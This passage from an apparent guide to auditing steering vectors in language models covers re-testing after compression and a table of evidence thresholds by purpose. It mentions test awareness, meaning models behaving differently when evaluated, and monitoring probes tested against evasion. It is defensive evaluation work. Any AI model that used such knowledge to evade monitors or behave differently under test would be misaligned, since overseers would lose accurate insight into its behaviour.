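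A new model version, fine-tuning, a different system prompt or a new language is a reason to repeat the audit. So is compression, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Bhandari and Wade computed separate vectors for full-precision and compressed versions of their models, and the cosines between them were at least 0.945. Compression could still change the models' performance, even when the vectors were similar. Without steering, Mistral-7B solved 54.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems at full precision and 36.5 per cent with 4-bit weights. The right baseline is the compressed model without steering, because a team that used the original model instead would attribute a loss caused by compression to the vector.

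### Evidence required for each purpose

A customer-support style vector needs most of this audit. A researcher who only reports that a direction exists needs less of it, because no customers are affected. A developer who steers against test awareness to predict how a model will behave in deployment needs more, including strong evidence that the vector is specific to that concept. As Xu and Sun point out, the measured effect may come from something the vector shares with neighbouring concepts.

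In the table, C marks a common statistical convention and J marks a judgement that a developer should adapt to the stakes.

| Purpose | Evidence required | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Effect on held-out inputs; comparison with random and competing directions; side effects reported at the same strength | p < 0.05 after correction for multiple tests (C) |
| Internal testing | The same, plus a check that the vector doesn't itself remove a safeguard | Effect at least twice that of the competing direction (J) |
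| Monitoring with a probe | False alarms and missed cases at the threshold in use, on real traffic, long inputs and attempts at evasion | At least half of alerts correct (J) |
| User-facing style | The full audit, a prompt-only comparison and a staged release | 95% interval (C) within limits of 2 to 3 points (J); broken replies below 1% (J) |
| Safety-critical control | All of the above, attacks by testers who know about the edit, and a second safeguard that works without it | No severe failures in 3,000 trials, which rules out rates above about 0.1% (J) with 95% confidence (C) |
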